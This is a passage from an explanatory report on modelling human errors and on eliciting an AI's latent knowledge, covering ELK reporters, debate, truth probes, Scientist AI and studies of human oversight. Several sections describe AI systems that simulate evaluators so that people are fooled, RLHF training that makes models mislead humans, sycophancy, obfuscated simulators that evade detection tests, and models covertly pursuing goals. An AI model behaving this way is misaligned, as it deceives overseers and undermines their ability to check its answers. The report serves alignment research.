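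LeGris and colleagues applied the method to two openly available language models that reason at length before answering. They ran one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, at three levels of reasoning effort. The last column of the table shows how much shorter the faulty programs were than those for correct answers, on the 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models sometimes got wrong:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong attempts reproduced | Extra shortening |
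|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3% |

People get about 59.9% of these puzzles right on a single attempt. Like people, the models tended to oversimplify, and they did so more when they reasoned less. The researchers changed only the effort within the same model, so this supports the idea that limited effort causes the oversimplification. They couldn't vary people's effort in the same way. The most common mistake for both people and models was using the wrong feature.

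These similarities don't make a model's mistakes a substitute for a person's. People's success rates on each puzzle correlated only weakly with a model's (0.30 to 0.34), while the models' success rates correlated much more strongly with one another (0.49 to 0.82). LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human from machine errors by the functions that the faulty programs added or removed. Given one human and one machine error from the same puzzle, the classifiers correctly identified which was which 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Machine errors more often involved extra arithmetic, while human errors more often left out a drawing or colouring step.

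The classifiers did only slightly better than chance for the two most accurate versions. More accurate models may therefore make mistakes that look more human on a given puzzle, but this is uncertain because there were so few shared puzzles.

### More than one program for the same mistake

The method found a median of two programs for each distinct wrong answer it could reproduce, and twelve for one answer. In one case, the correct program picks the least common colour. One faulty version always picks green instead, and another also changes how it selects the objects, but both produce the same wrong grid. At most one of them can be the person's rule, and LeGris and colleagues don't yet have a way to decide which is more likely.

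To measure how serious this is, they altered correct programs in known ways, checked 148 of the results by hand and gave the method only the wrong answers. When allowed to change up to three lines, the method found a matching program in all but one case. But it found the actual altered program only about two thirds of the time, even though most of the alterations affected a single line. It identified the type of mistake correctly in 76.4% of cases. Real people's rules may be further from the correct program, or impossible to write in this language, so the method probably identifies them less often.

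New answers from the same person could help test an explanation of their error. The method starts from the wrong answer and searches for a program that produces it, so reproducing that answer doesn't count as a prediction. LeGris and colleagues report no test of whether a program predicts what the person would do next. Such a test was easier in the subtraction studies, because a child uses the same procedure for a whole page of sums, while every ARC puzzle has a new rule. But researchers could give the person a second grid for the same puzzle, chosen so that the programs that reproduced the first answer give different outputs. If the person's new answer matched one of those outputs, that program would have predicted it, as the child's subtraction rule predicted answers to new sums.

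Even a program that passed would explain only part of the mistake. LeGris and colleagues caution that their programs describe the rule a person may have applied, not how the person arrived at it. Two people might both colour the rightmost shape red, one because she stopped checking after the second example and the other because he misread the third. Advice to check every example would help her but probably not him. LeGris and colleagues suggest telling such people apart by timing their responses, tracking their eye movements and asking them to think aloud.

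## Would a system that knows people are wrong say so?

People often need to know only that they have made a mistake, not the exact rule behind it. A system that represents both the right answer and the answer people would give has the information it needs to warn them. Its developers still have to train it to give the right answer when the two answers differ.

In a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a part called the reporter to the AI in the vault example. The reporter reads the internal state of the predictor, the model that forecasts the footage, and answers questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases they can label with confidence, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly in cases they can't judge.

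At least two very different reporters could pass this training with a perfect score. A direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them. ARC later ran a competition for ways to get the first and not the second, which drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compare the two reporters in a pair of worlds with identical footage:

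| What happened | What the footage shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief hacked the camera and took the diamond | The diamond | Yes | No |

The simulator's answer is h(x), the judgement a person would reach, and the translator's is p(x), the system's own prediction. In the second world, the difference between them is the human error. Someone who had both reporters, and knew which was which, could look for disagreements between them to find the cases where people would be fooled.

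The comparison still depends on an accurate p(x). In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish a truthful answer, which matches the facts, from an honest one, which is the most probable under the system's own model of the world. A direct translator is honest but can be wrong. They prove that in suitable environments the honest answer is also the truthful one once a system is capable enough and has enough evidence to guess correctly.

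### The two answers as formulas

Christiano has written the two behaviours as formulas. The human simulator computes

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

and the direct translator computes

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

- q is the question, and ω is what the person can observe, such as the footage.
- s is a possible history of the world in the person's terms, which include diamonds, thieves and cameras. P is the probability the person gives to each history, and O(s) is what the person would observe if s had happened.
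- s′, P′ and O′ are the AI's equivalents. Its histories may be in quite different terms, such as voltages and memory cells.
- c translates the AI's histories into the person's.
- Answer turns probabilities over the person's histories into a reply in ordinary language.

The vertical bar means "given that". HumanAnswer keeps the human histories that fit the footage and uses their probabilities to determine the reply. IntendedAnswer keeps the AI's histories that fit the footage, translates them, and then determines the reply.

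Suppose the vault's software has read the same location in its memory thousands of times. The AI represents this as a way to corrupt the neighbouring memory, which holds the camera's images. The person has never heard of such an attack. Before either of them takes the footage into account, they might give these probabilities (the AI's are already in human terms):

| History | What the footage would show | Person's probability | AI's probability |
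|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | The diamond | 98% | 4% |
| Diamond gone, camera corrupted | The diamond | 1% | 95% |
| Diamond gone, camera working | An empty pedestal | 1% | 1% |

The footage shows the diamond, which rules out the last history. HumanAnswer then gives a 98/99 chance that the diamond is safe, or about 99%. IntendedAnswer gives 4/99, or about 4%. If the AI is right about the attack, the person is overconfident by about 95 percentage points.

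The person in this example reasons perfectly and goes wrong only because she doesn't know about the attack. Christiano's formula treats people as perfect reasoners, so the difference between the formulas captures errors that come from ignorance but not errors in reasoning, such as ignoring the prevalence in the mammogram problem. A simulator that learned from real people's answers would copy both kinds of error.

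The formula for the direct translator also assumes that a suitable c exists. *Natural Latents* (2025) studies when one model's hidden variable must be a function of another's if both models make the same predictions about what they observe. The hidden variable must account for the connections between different parts of the observations, and, roughly speaking, each of those parts must be enough to reveal it. The presence of a diamond could meet these conditions if two working cameras both show it. If tampering leaves no trace in any of the footage, nothing the person observes reveals whether the diamond is there. In that case, where people most need a translator, the theorem doesn't guarantee a suitable c, although one may still exist.

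### Why human labels can favour the simulator

The simulator and the translator give the same answers wherever the labels are right, so those labels don't favor either. Predictable human mistakes, which matter much more than noise in the labels, favor the simulator because it matches the wrong label and the translator doesn't. If people label a billion cases and make such a mistake once in a million, the simulator matches a thousand more labels than the translator.

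In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Developers could stop training the reporter to reproduce each label. They would compare its answer with an alternative and penalise it only when a person is confident that the alternative is better. An honest answer then only has to avoid being clearly worse.
- A second AI could point out ways in which a label might be wrong, so that people give no label when they are unsure.
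- Better learning methods could reduce the number of labels. If 10,000 are enough, people can afford an error rate well below one in 10,000, whereas a billion labels without a single mistake would need a rate of about one in a billion.
- Developers could search for the few labels that do most to push training towards the simulator, and then check or discard them.

The second remedy relies on the claim this report examines. Christiano and colleagues expect criticism of labels to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict events, human judgements and the truth, since it "must have a relatively clear model of human inferences". They give no further argument, and the "must" is too strong, because the network that predicted orbits did so without learning the law of gravity.

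A critic could flag a doubtful label without such a model, though, by noticing that the predicted human answer differs from the right one. Knowing the right answer is the harder requirement, because an AI that can state the truth in human terms already has a working direct translator, which is what the labels were supposed to produce. The remedy therefore looks most useful where the critic can learn from ground truth that doesn't depend on the labellers.

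Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report on a different problem, which remains even if every label is right. Both reporters then score perfectly, and nobody can say which one training will produce. Friedl and colleagues have since proved a theorem about a version of each problem. The first shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions simulates the evaluator. The second shows that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may still produce the simulator.

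They illustrate the second theorem with an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels every training example correctly. The AI might learn to predict which code is correct, or which code the engineer would call correct. Nobody can tell which it has learned until it judges code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

The second theorem shows only that training "may" go wrong, not how often. It also doesn't cover methods that favour some capable systems over others, for example by looking at how the systems compute their answers, so such methods might avoid the problem. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share a set of concepts, which leaves out the difficulty of finding c.

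### Training that makes errors harder to notice

A system that learns from human approval can make people worse at judging, whereas a pure simulator would leave them as wrong as they were before. Wen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that such training raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 on programming tasks, without making the models better at either.

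The first theorem of Friedl and colleagues gives a general reason to expect trouble whenever raters make mistakes that a system can learn, although it describes systems that earn the maximum reward, which no real model does. Flattery is a more familiar form of the problem. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites evidence that assistants trained on human feedback often agree with users' false beliefs, probably because raters reward agreement. Such an assistant uses what it has picked up about the user's mistaken belief to repeat the mistake.

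*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to use this sensitivity to evaluators. During training, developers vary the oversight from poor to good and tell the model how good it is in each case. When they use the model, they tell it that its evaluator is ideal. The model is meant to learn how answers change as evaluators improve, and to extend that trend beyond any evaluator in its training.

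The weakness is that the model might interpret "ideal" in either of two ways. If it takes an ideal evaluator to be one who knows everything the model does, it will answer as a direct translator would. But it might just as well take the ideal evaluator to be a very careful person with more cameras, who would still miss an attack that no person understands. Both interpretations fit the training data if all the real evaluators were human.

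### Ways to catch a simulator

Christiano and colleagues test each proposal by looking for any conceivable case in which it fails. The first proposal is to train on better labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. A human operator uses weakness 9 to tamper with the camera and labels the case correctly. An observer who thinks only of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. Training on the operator's labels penalises a reporter that simulates this observer.

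A reporter that simulates a tireless observer who checks all hundred weaknesses isn't penalised. It would match the operator's labels but still fail on an attack that uses physics unknown to any person. AI assistance, including debate between AI systems, could teach the labellers more physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor might still learn faster than people could with that help.

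Another approach is to make training prefer reporters that are simple or fast. A preference for simplicity may stop favouring the translator as the AI's model of the world becomes more detailed. The simulator needs a whole model of how people think, but that model stays the same size. The translator has to include c, which may become more complicated. For example, if the AI represents the room as atoms, it takes a complicated rule to count the people in it. At some point the simulator becomes the simpler of the two. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about speed, because the translator can look up facts that the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to infer the causes of the footage.

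One proposal from the competition was to train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal state, and to penalise the reporter if this model does well. A human simulator has to do much of the same work as a person who looks at the footage, so its internal state should be useful for predicting other things about people, such as how unsure they will feel. The internal state of a direct translator should be less useful for this.

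The Alignment Research Center rejected the proposal because training could produce an obfuscated simulator. Programmers can scramble a program so that it gives the same outputs but its parts are hard to reuse. A simulator scrambled this way would give the same answers but be useless to the second model. If simulating people is much simpler than translating, the scrambled simulator would also be simpler than the translator, so a preference for simplicity wouldn't exclude it.

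This shows that the test can fail, but not that it usually would. Nothing in ordinary training encourages scrambling a simulator, although a penalty for being useful would. A more mundane weakness is that the test assumes the simulator reasons somewhat as people do. A simulator that relied on surface regularities, as a table of past answers does, could predict the labels while revealing little else about people, and so pass the test without any scrambling.

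Another proposal is for developers to penalise abrupt changes in a system's answers when the case changes only slightly. This resembles the method of changing the case to test an explanation. In one example, a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The first attempt takes a second, the next half a second, then a quarter, and by the tenth the screen goes up between two frames, so the footage shows nothing odd. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because the thief did nearly the same thing, whereas a human simulator reports a theft in the first nine attempts and none in the tenth.

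To do so, they need to know which situations are similar, and the obvious measure is how close the predictor's internal states are. But close states may not represent similar situations. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the situation it describes. The direct translator's answers would then often jump between close states too.

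Simulators may also be detectable from the statistics of many answers. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, an innocent-looking action gives a 49% chance of tampering and an independent 1% chance that the vault protects the diamond. The person notices the action but thinks each outcome has a 1% chance. The footage shows a diamond about half the time. When it does, the person considers the two explanations equally likely, so the simulator reports tampering in about 25% of all cases and successful protection in about 25%, but almost never both. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and protection in 1%, independently of each other.

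An overseer might well wonder why, according to the simulator, two unrelated events almost never happen together. But training a reporter to avoid suspicious patterns also rewards one that simulates the overseer's checks and invents a consistent story. Christiano and colleagues consider their argument on this point far from conclusive, and think some check of this kind might make honesty the easiest option.

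### Do language models represent truth separately from belief?

The reporters discussed so far are imaginary, but researchers can look for something like a direct translator in existing language models. They use probes, simple formulas that read a property from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Marks and Tegmark found that large models represent whether a statement is true along roughly a single direction in the space of possible activations. Li and colleagues (2023) made a model's answers more truthful by pushing its activations in such a direction, which suggests that the model uses the information. Burns and colleagues (2022) had already found directions of this kind without using any labels for the internal states, which avoided copying labellers' mistakes.

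These results also have limits. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes that the direction can shift when a statement contains a negation, that it may reflect quirks of a particular dataset, and that a model's outputs sometimes don't match it. Some apparent knowledge of truth may be knowledge of style, because encyclopaedia articles are more reliable than casual posts. However, the paper found that models also learn a representation of truth that doesn't depend on vocabulary, though this takes more training.

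The paper describes the "truth" that the probes detect as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. This is a good substitute for truth when most writers are right, but if most of them share a mistake, a probe for this property would classify the mistake as true. A probe could therefore be very accurate on the capitals of countries but repeat the popular view on the questions where someone wanted to check that view.

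*Social Priors* (2026) gives an idea of how robust such probes have become. It uses a method by Bürger and colleagues, which describes the activations for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for statements of the same kind, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G tracks truth whether or not the statement contains a negation, while t_P reverses for negated statements. Separating the two addresses the earlier problem with negation. The probe scores each statement by how far its activations lie along t_G.

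The researchers fitted this direction once, on the model Qwen3-32B, and applied it unchanged to 15 versions of the model that had gone through further training. On 200 new statements, the chance that a random true statement scored higher than a random false one was between 94% and 100%, with a median of 96%. The direction worked less well for flagging true statements with few false positives. A threshold that let through 1% of the false statements typically let through only half of the true ones, and one that let through 5% of the false statements let through 76% of the true ones.

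The paper uses the probe to measure which account of the world a model accepts. Each version of the model accepted one of four accounts and rejected the other three. Friedl and colleagues describe such a probe as a tool for finding what an honest answer would be, whether or not that answer is truthful. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that Slocum and colleagues (2025) found further training can plant false beliefs that behave much like a model's real knowledge, although planted beliefs that contradict basic facts about the world remained brittle.

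The role-playing paper studies a model that speaks as somebody else, such as a person from an earlier century. To distinguish playing a character from adopting the character's beliefs, the paper contrasts claims that people of an era believed with claims that were false in that era. This is closer to the distinction between the two reporters, because a model can predict what a historical figure would say and still represent the claim as false.

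Together, these results make it likely that language models contain usable information about truth that their answers don't always reflect. They are weaker evidence that a model represents the truth about a question that most people get wrong. A better experiment would use questions like the mammogram problem and test whether one probe can recover the right answer, and another the typical human answer, from the same activations. Someone who knew the right answer would still have to check which probe was which.

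### Treating what people say as evidence

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want to keep an AI from confusing opinion with truth by preparing its data differently before training starts. They proposed a system called Scientist AI in 2025, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the current design. The training data would contain statements such as "Dr Smith wrote in 1980 that a positive mammogram means a 75% chance of cancer", rather than the bare claim about mammograms. The attributed statement is true even if Dr Smith was wrong about the risk.

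In this design, a program first rewrites each source as a record of who claimed what, leaving only measurements, proofs and the results of computations as plain facts. For every recorded claim, the system must then consider "the claim is true" as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. A predictor estimates how probable it is that the claim is true, given all the data. Users ask about the claim itself, in the form reserved for facts, which is meant to get the direct translator's answer. Asking what someone would say about the claim is meant to get the human simulator's answer instead.

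By Bayes' theorem, how strongly people's assertions support a claim depends on how much more likely they would be to make them if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a writer would assert it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false. One such assertion raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Five writers who reached their views independently raise them to 3⁵ to 1, or 99.6%. If four of the five copied the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1. If writers are so prone to this mistake that they would assert the claim 90% of the time whether or not it were true, the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many of them assert it.

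The figure for how often people assert a false claim is a judgement predictor's estimate of human error. Scientist AI can correct a widespread mistake only if this estimate is good, or if it has enough direct evidence to outweigh what people say. If the estimate is too low, the system will treat people's agreement as strong evidence and report the false claim as probably true. It would give much the same answers as a human simulator, even though its data separated facts from claims. But it doesn't need to represent the steps that led people to the mistake, because the calculation needs only how often the error occurs and how far it spreads from one writer to another.

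Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after the system gives an answer, including whether people like the answer. This removes one problem with training on approval, because training would not reward the system for making a wrong answer more convincing.

Much of the rest is still theoretical. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that rewrites sources but gives no complete algorithm. Its main result is a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about how rare such predictors are and how training selects among them. The proof covers harms that require many coordinated false answers and explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A system that overrates human opinion on some topic could make such mistakes without being dangerous in the paper's sense.

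The paper also answers the objection that, outside mathematics and science, nearly all the data would be claims, so the system might never learn what it means for an everyday statement to be a fact. Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact often explains many claims from different sources, so facts should be the simplest explanation, and that the structure of language should help the system apply the distinction between facts and claims to new subjects. They present both points as assumptions that still need testing. The first is doubtful for widespread errors, because a shared misconception can explain many claims just as simply as a fact does.

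Friedl and colleagues make a more basic criticism, stating that their results apply to systems like Scientist AI as well as to agents. (Ward is an author of both papers.) The theorems don't fit Scientist AI exactly, because they are about systems that learn from an evaluator's verdicts, and Scientist AI would not receive any. But a similar ambiguity remains if "the claim is true" and "careful people would accept the claim" explain the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have not fully solved eliciting latent knowledge, and that the system's internal state could contain beliefs it can't put into words. They argue that their safety result doesn't need a full solution.

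Users who want to know where people are wrong need more than that safety result, because they also have to trust the system's estimate of how often people make a given kind of mistake. The system can learn this rate from subjects where measurements or proofs expose the mistakes, but it then has to apply the rate to subjects where nothing exposes them.

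## Can human errors be predicted on questions nobody can check?

Any system that predicts human errors runs into the same difficulty as Scientist AI. Researchers can study mistakes in chess or forecasting because they eventually learn the right answers, but people most need warnings on questions where nobody knows the answer. In the bail and heart-attack studies, outcomes were missing for only some people, whereas for some questions every outcome is missing.

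*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of developers who want to know whether a new AI would covertly pursue its own goals if it had a chance to do serious harm. They can't safely give it that chance, so they test it in safer settings, and somebody has to judge how much those tests reveal. If people systematically misjudge this, no record of past cases will show it.

Developers could train a system to predict human errors on questions with known answers, then use it on questions nobody can check. This works if people go wrong in the same way on both kinds of question, but nobody can confirm that directly. As the paper points out, measuring how well training carries over to a task requires a way to score performance on that task, which is what developers lacked in the first place. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that don't need a full set of right answers.

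### Debate with a judge who is sometimes wrong

In debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. The debaters break a complicated claim into smaller ones and pursue the one they disagree about until they reach a question a person can answer directly. The whole argument is like a tree with a human answer at the end of each branch, and a debate follows one branch so that nobody has to check them all. The method therefore relies heavily on the human answers.

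Taking a majority vote reduces the effect of random errors in people's answers. If each person has a 60% chance of being right and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority answer of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time. But asking more people doesn't help on a question that most people get wrong.

One proposal deals with such systematic errors by assuming that they are rare, without assuming that anyone knows where they are:

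Pr(the human answer to x is wrong) ≤ ε, where x is drawn from μ

Here μ is a distribution of questions, which specifies how often each question comes up, and ε is a small fraction such as 1%.

Suppose one debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ as unreliable. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

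This protects against a false claim that would win only because people answer some questions wrongly. Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers, since by assumption they are few enough to fit within his allowance. The debate then goes as it would with an infallible judge, and Alice loses. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that wins no matter which fraction ε of the answers Bob replaces.

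If Bob's ability is limited, he has to predict human errors, although the researchers who run the debate don't. He can mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, so he may miss mistakes whose pattern he hasn't learned. It is unclear how much of the guarantee still holds in that case. Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so a win for him doesn't show that the claim was false or that people had made a mistake.

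The rule may also give Bob too much power. If μ is spread evenly over a million questions and ε is 1%, he can mark 10,000 of them, which might include every question that is relevant to the claim. One critic offered an analogy in which the judge always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. In a debate about one program, Bob can overrule the judge on every relevant program, because these are a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice then wins only if she can prove her answer without the judge. The critic wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, but debates on specialised subjects could well have this problem.

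### The questions that reach the judge

The guarantee also depends on whether μ describes the questions people ordinarily face or the questions trained debaters put to the judge, which may be very different. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. If half the questions that reach the judge come from that 1%, at least half of the judge's answers are wrong.

More generally, if no question is more than k times as common in debates as it is ordinarily, the error rate in debates is at most kε. In the example, the difficult questions became 50 times as common, so the error rate rose from 1% to 50%. A debater defending a false claim has a reason to make k as large as possible.

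Researchers can see which questions trained debaters ask, so they could define ε on those questions instead. They would then have to know how accurate people are on some very strange questions, and the questions could change whenever the debaters received more training.

Even if researchers know μ and trust people on most of it, Bob's rule has to cover more questions than anyone could list. The proposed solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the main debate. Whenever the researchers need to know whether the rule marks a question, they ask Cliff whether he would mark it, then reset him so that his answers can't depend on one another. To check that he stays within the allowance, they ask him about a random sample from μ. If ε is 1% and the sample contains 10,000 questions, he should mark about 100 at most.

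That check doesn't require knowing the right answers, because it measures how often Cliff overrules people, not how often they are wrong. Its weakness is that Cliff must work out a strategy for the whole debate in advance, which could be very hard.

A critic asked how any experiment could verify the choice of ε when many of the questions have no ground truth to compare the human answers with. The proposal's defenders gave two replies. The first was that people often become more accurate when they have more time, more expertise or a larger team, so comparing their ordinary answers with the answers they give under those conditions provides some information about ε (if μ is known). The second was that developers could raise ε until the AI stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This would give them the most protection they could have while the AI remained useful, but nothing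 ensures that it would be enough for the mistakes people actually make. The first approach is more promising, although it treats the answers given under better conditions as if they were right.

### Predicting what a person would think after longer

Slow, careful judgements take a long time to collect. Finding the errors in a lecture, for example, might take five hours of fact-checking. A system might be able to predict these judgements instead, and the difference between a person's quick answer and the predicted slow one would then be an estimate of their error. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to make such predictions in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, hoping to train a model on many quick judgements and a few slow ones.

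The researchers collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. In one task, people answered questions about quantities without looking anything up, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it over the next 60 seconds, and then had up to 180 more seconds to revise it again. In the other task, they could use a search engine to judge whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

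The models had to predict the probability that a particular person gave at the end. The table shows the mean squared errors:

| Method | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best model, trained with all the slow judgements | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best model, trained with 97% of the slow judgements removed | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Given the truth, predicts that people are certain of it | 0.216 | 0.242 |
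| Given the truth, predicts people's average answer to true or false statements | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The best models reduced the error by 29% for the estimates and only 10% for the political statements. Most of the gain on political statements remained when the models had few slow judgements to learn from, which is mildly encouraging for the original idea.

The last two rows show how much an outcome predictor could contribute. Giving a model the truth made its predictions worse when it assumed people would be certain of that truth. A model that was also given people's typical level of confidence beat all the others on political statements, even though the only information it had about each statement was whether it was true.

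Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test. People were more accurate after thinking for longer, but by less than the researchers had expected, and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. The best-performing model on the full data relied on how others had answered the same question, and did not use the question's wording or the person's identity. Such a model can't predict anything about a question that nobody has answered yet.

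Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, so the language models of the time overfitted. Today's models start with much more knowledge of language and the world, so the disappointing results are weak evidence of how well they would do. *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains the larger plan of Ought, a research organisation that took part in the project. Ought wanted to train fast systems to predict the judgements of people who had more and more help.

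Even a perfect predictor of slow judgements would be a human simulator that imitates a more patient human, so it would share any mistake that patience doesn't correct. A person who thinks for longer will often notice the sort of mistake the squash players made, since one sentence was enough to change their minds. But people who don't accept the rule behind the card puzzle may stay wrong however long they think.

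### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Another approach keeps the person's mistaken rating but interprets it differently. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose to model what evaluators believe an AI has done. They begin with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the training system were given the evaluators' belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it could count their approval in favour of grasping.

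In the formal version, λ lists the features that a behaviour really has, b lists the features that the evaluator believes it has, and R gives the value that the evaluator places on each feature. Then

rating = b · R

true value = λ · R

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its value and adding up the results. If the system knows b for enough rated cases, it can solve for R and then use λ to calculate the true values.

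Lang and Forré give an example in which an evaluator cares about four features of code: whether it has a security flaw, whether it has a syntax error, how simple it is, and whether it is valid. One program is valid but has a security flaw that she doesn't notice, so its actual features are λ = (1, 0, 0, 1), but she believes they are b = (0, 0, 0, 1). If she notices no security flaws in any of the programs she rates, her ratings don't show how she feels about them, and the system could even infer that she likes them.

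Adding one valid program with a flaw she does notice solves the problem. Suppose she rates this program at −5 and rated the one with the unnoticed flaw at 5. She believes the two programs differ only in the flaw, so a flaw must be worth −10 to her. The system can then calculate that the program she rated at 5 is worth −5 by her own values.

The system has found the size and direction of her error without anyone giving it the correct rating. To do so, it needed information that the program contained a flaw and that she had missed it. Lang and Forré prove that a system with this kind of information can infer the true values if the features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believed she saw in the rated cases. Roughly, this means that the evaluator must have recognised every important kind of feature at least once. The rated cases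 could be simulations, so nobody has to wait for a real disaster, but the method can't help with a harm that people would fail to recognise even in a simulation.

Nobody has an exact model of an evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a looser model is enough if it can represent everything the exact one can and the ratings still leave no ambiguity. They suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model for λ, and an adapted version of the same model for b. The adapted version should not register anything the evaluator fails to notice, which they consider the most speculative part of the proposal. The work is entirely theoretical.

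The approach reduces the problem of missing ground truth but doesn't remove it. Researchers can partly check b by asking the evaluator whether she thinks the code has a flaw, even when nobody knows if it does. They can't check λ this way on questions that nobody can answer. They would have to trust the AI's own view of what it had done, and if that view was wrong, the AI could "correct" a rating that had been right.

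### Judges who know what the AI thinks

An evaluator's beliefs can also depend on the AI answer she is evaluating. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and 48 difficult two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation to or from Lojban, an invented language. Experts had verified the answers, so the researchers could score the freelancers on questions they were poorly equipped to check.

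For each question, participants first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their probabilities. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, they gave their final probabilities. Half the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had suggested to help them check its answer.

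Participants were right 74% of the time without the suggested questions and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even after their research, they did no better than if they had always agreed with GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time.

Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Someone who interpreted the evidence correctly should on average become less confident in a wrong answer, so this is stronger evidence of bias than deference to GPT-4 alone, which is reasonable towards a system that is usually right. Part of the effect may instead arise because online information is also misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. The research still helped somewhat, since participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

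Participants' accounts help explain this. Several said they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI, and took this as a reason to believe it. The questions it suggested often didn't help them. On the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could talk to it freely were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw a short AI-written argument for each answer reached 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the AI alone.

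An influential earlier study by Bowman and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant did better than either people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that people may have done this without much checking. On factual questions, conversations that led to a right answer were shorter than those that led to a wrong one (an average of 4.5 human turns versus 5.6), and people did best when they didn't consult the AI at all. People may have answered themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the AI when they didn't.

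That strategy can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and defers to the AI on the rest, where it is right 70% of the time. The person scores 40% + 0.7 × 60%, or 82%, without catching any of the AI's mistakes. But conversations could also be long because the questions are hard, and the reanalysis found no such pattern in a task about long stories.

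These experiments tested simple forms of help with 2023 models and non-expert judges. They didn't test multi-round debates. Recchia and colleagues cite studies where debate did better than a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half the time. But they know of no public test in which human judges with an oversight method did better than human judges who were just shown a leading model's own answer.

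The bias that Recchia and colleagues found is easy to predict, since the judge will probably agree with the AI. But if judges mostly repeat the AI's answer, their agreement provides little evidence that it is right, so a developer could not treat their approval as an independent check on a question without ground truth.

### Mistakes that get past the reviewers

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that training on human approval can also leave an AI with mostly the mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose an AI makes 90 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If training eliminates exactly the mistakes they catch, 4.5 obvious and 9 subtle ones remain on average. The AI then makes far fewer mistakes, but two thirds of them are subtle, up from a tenth.

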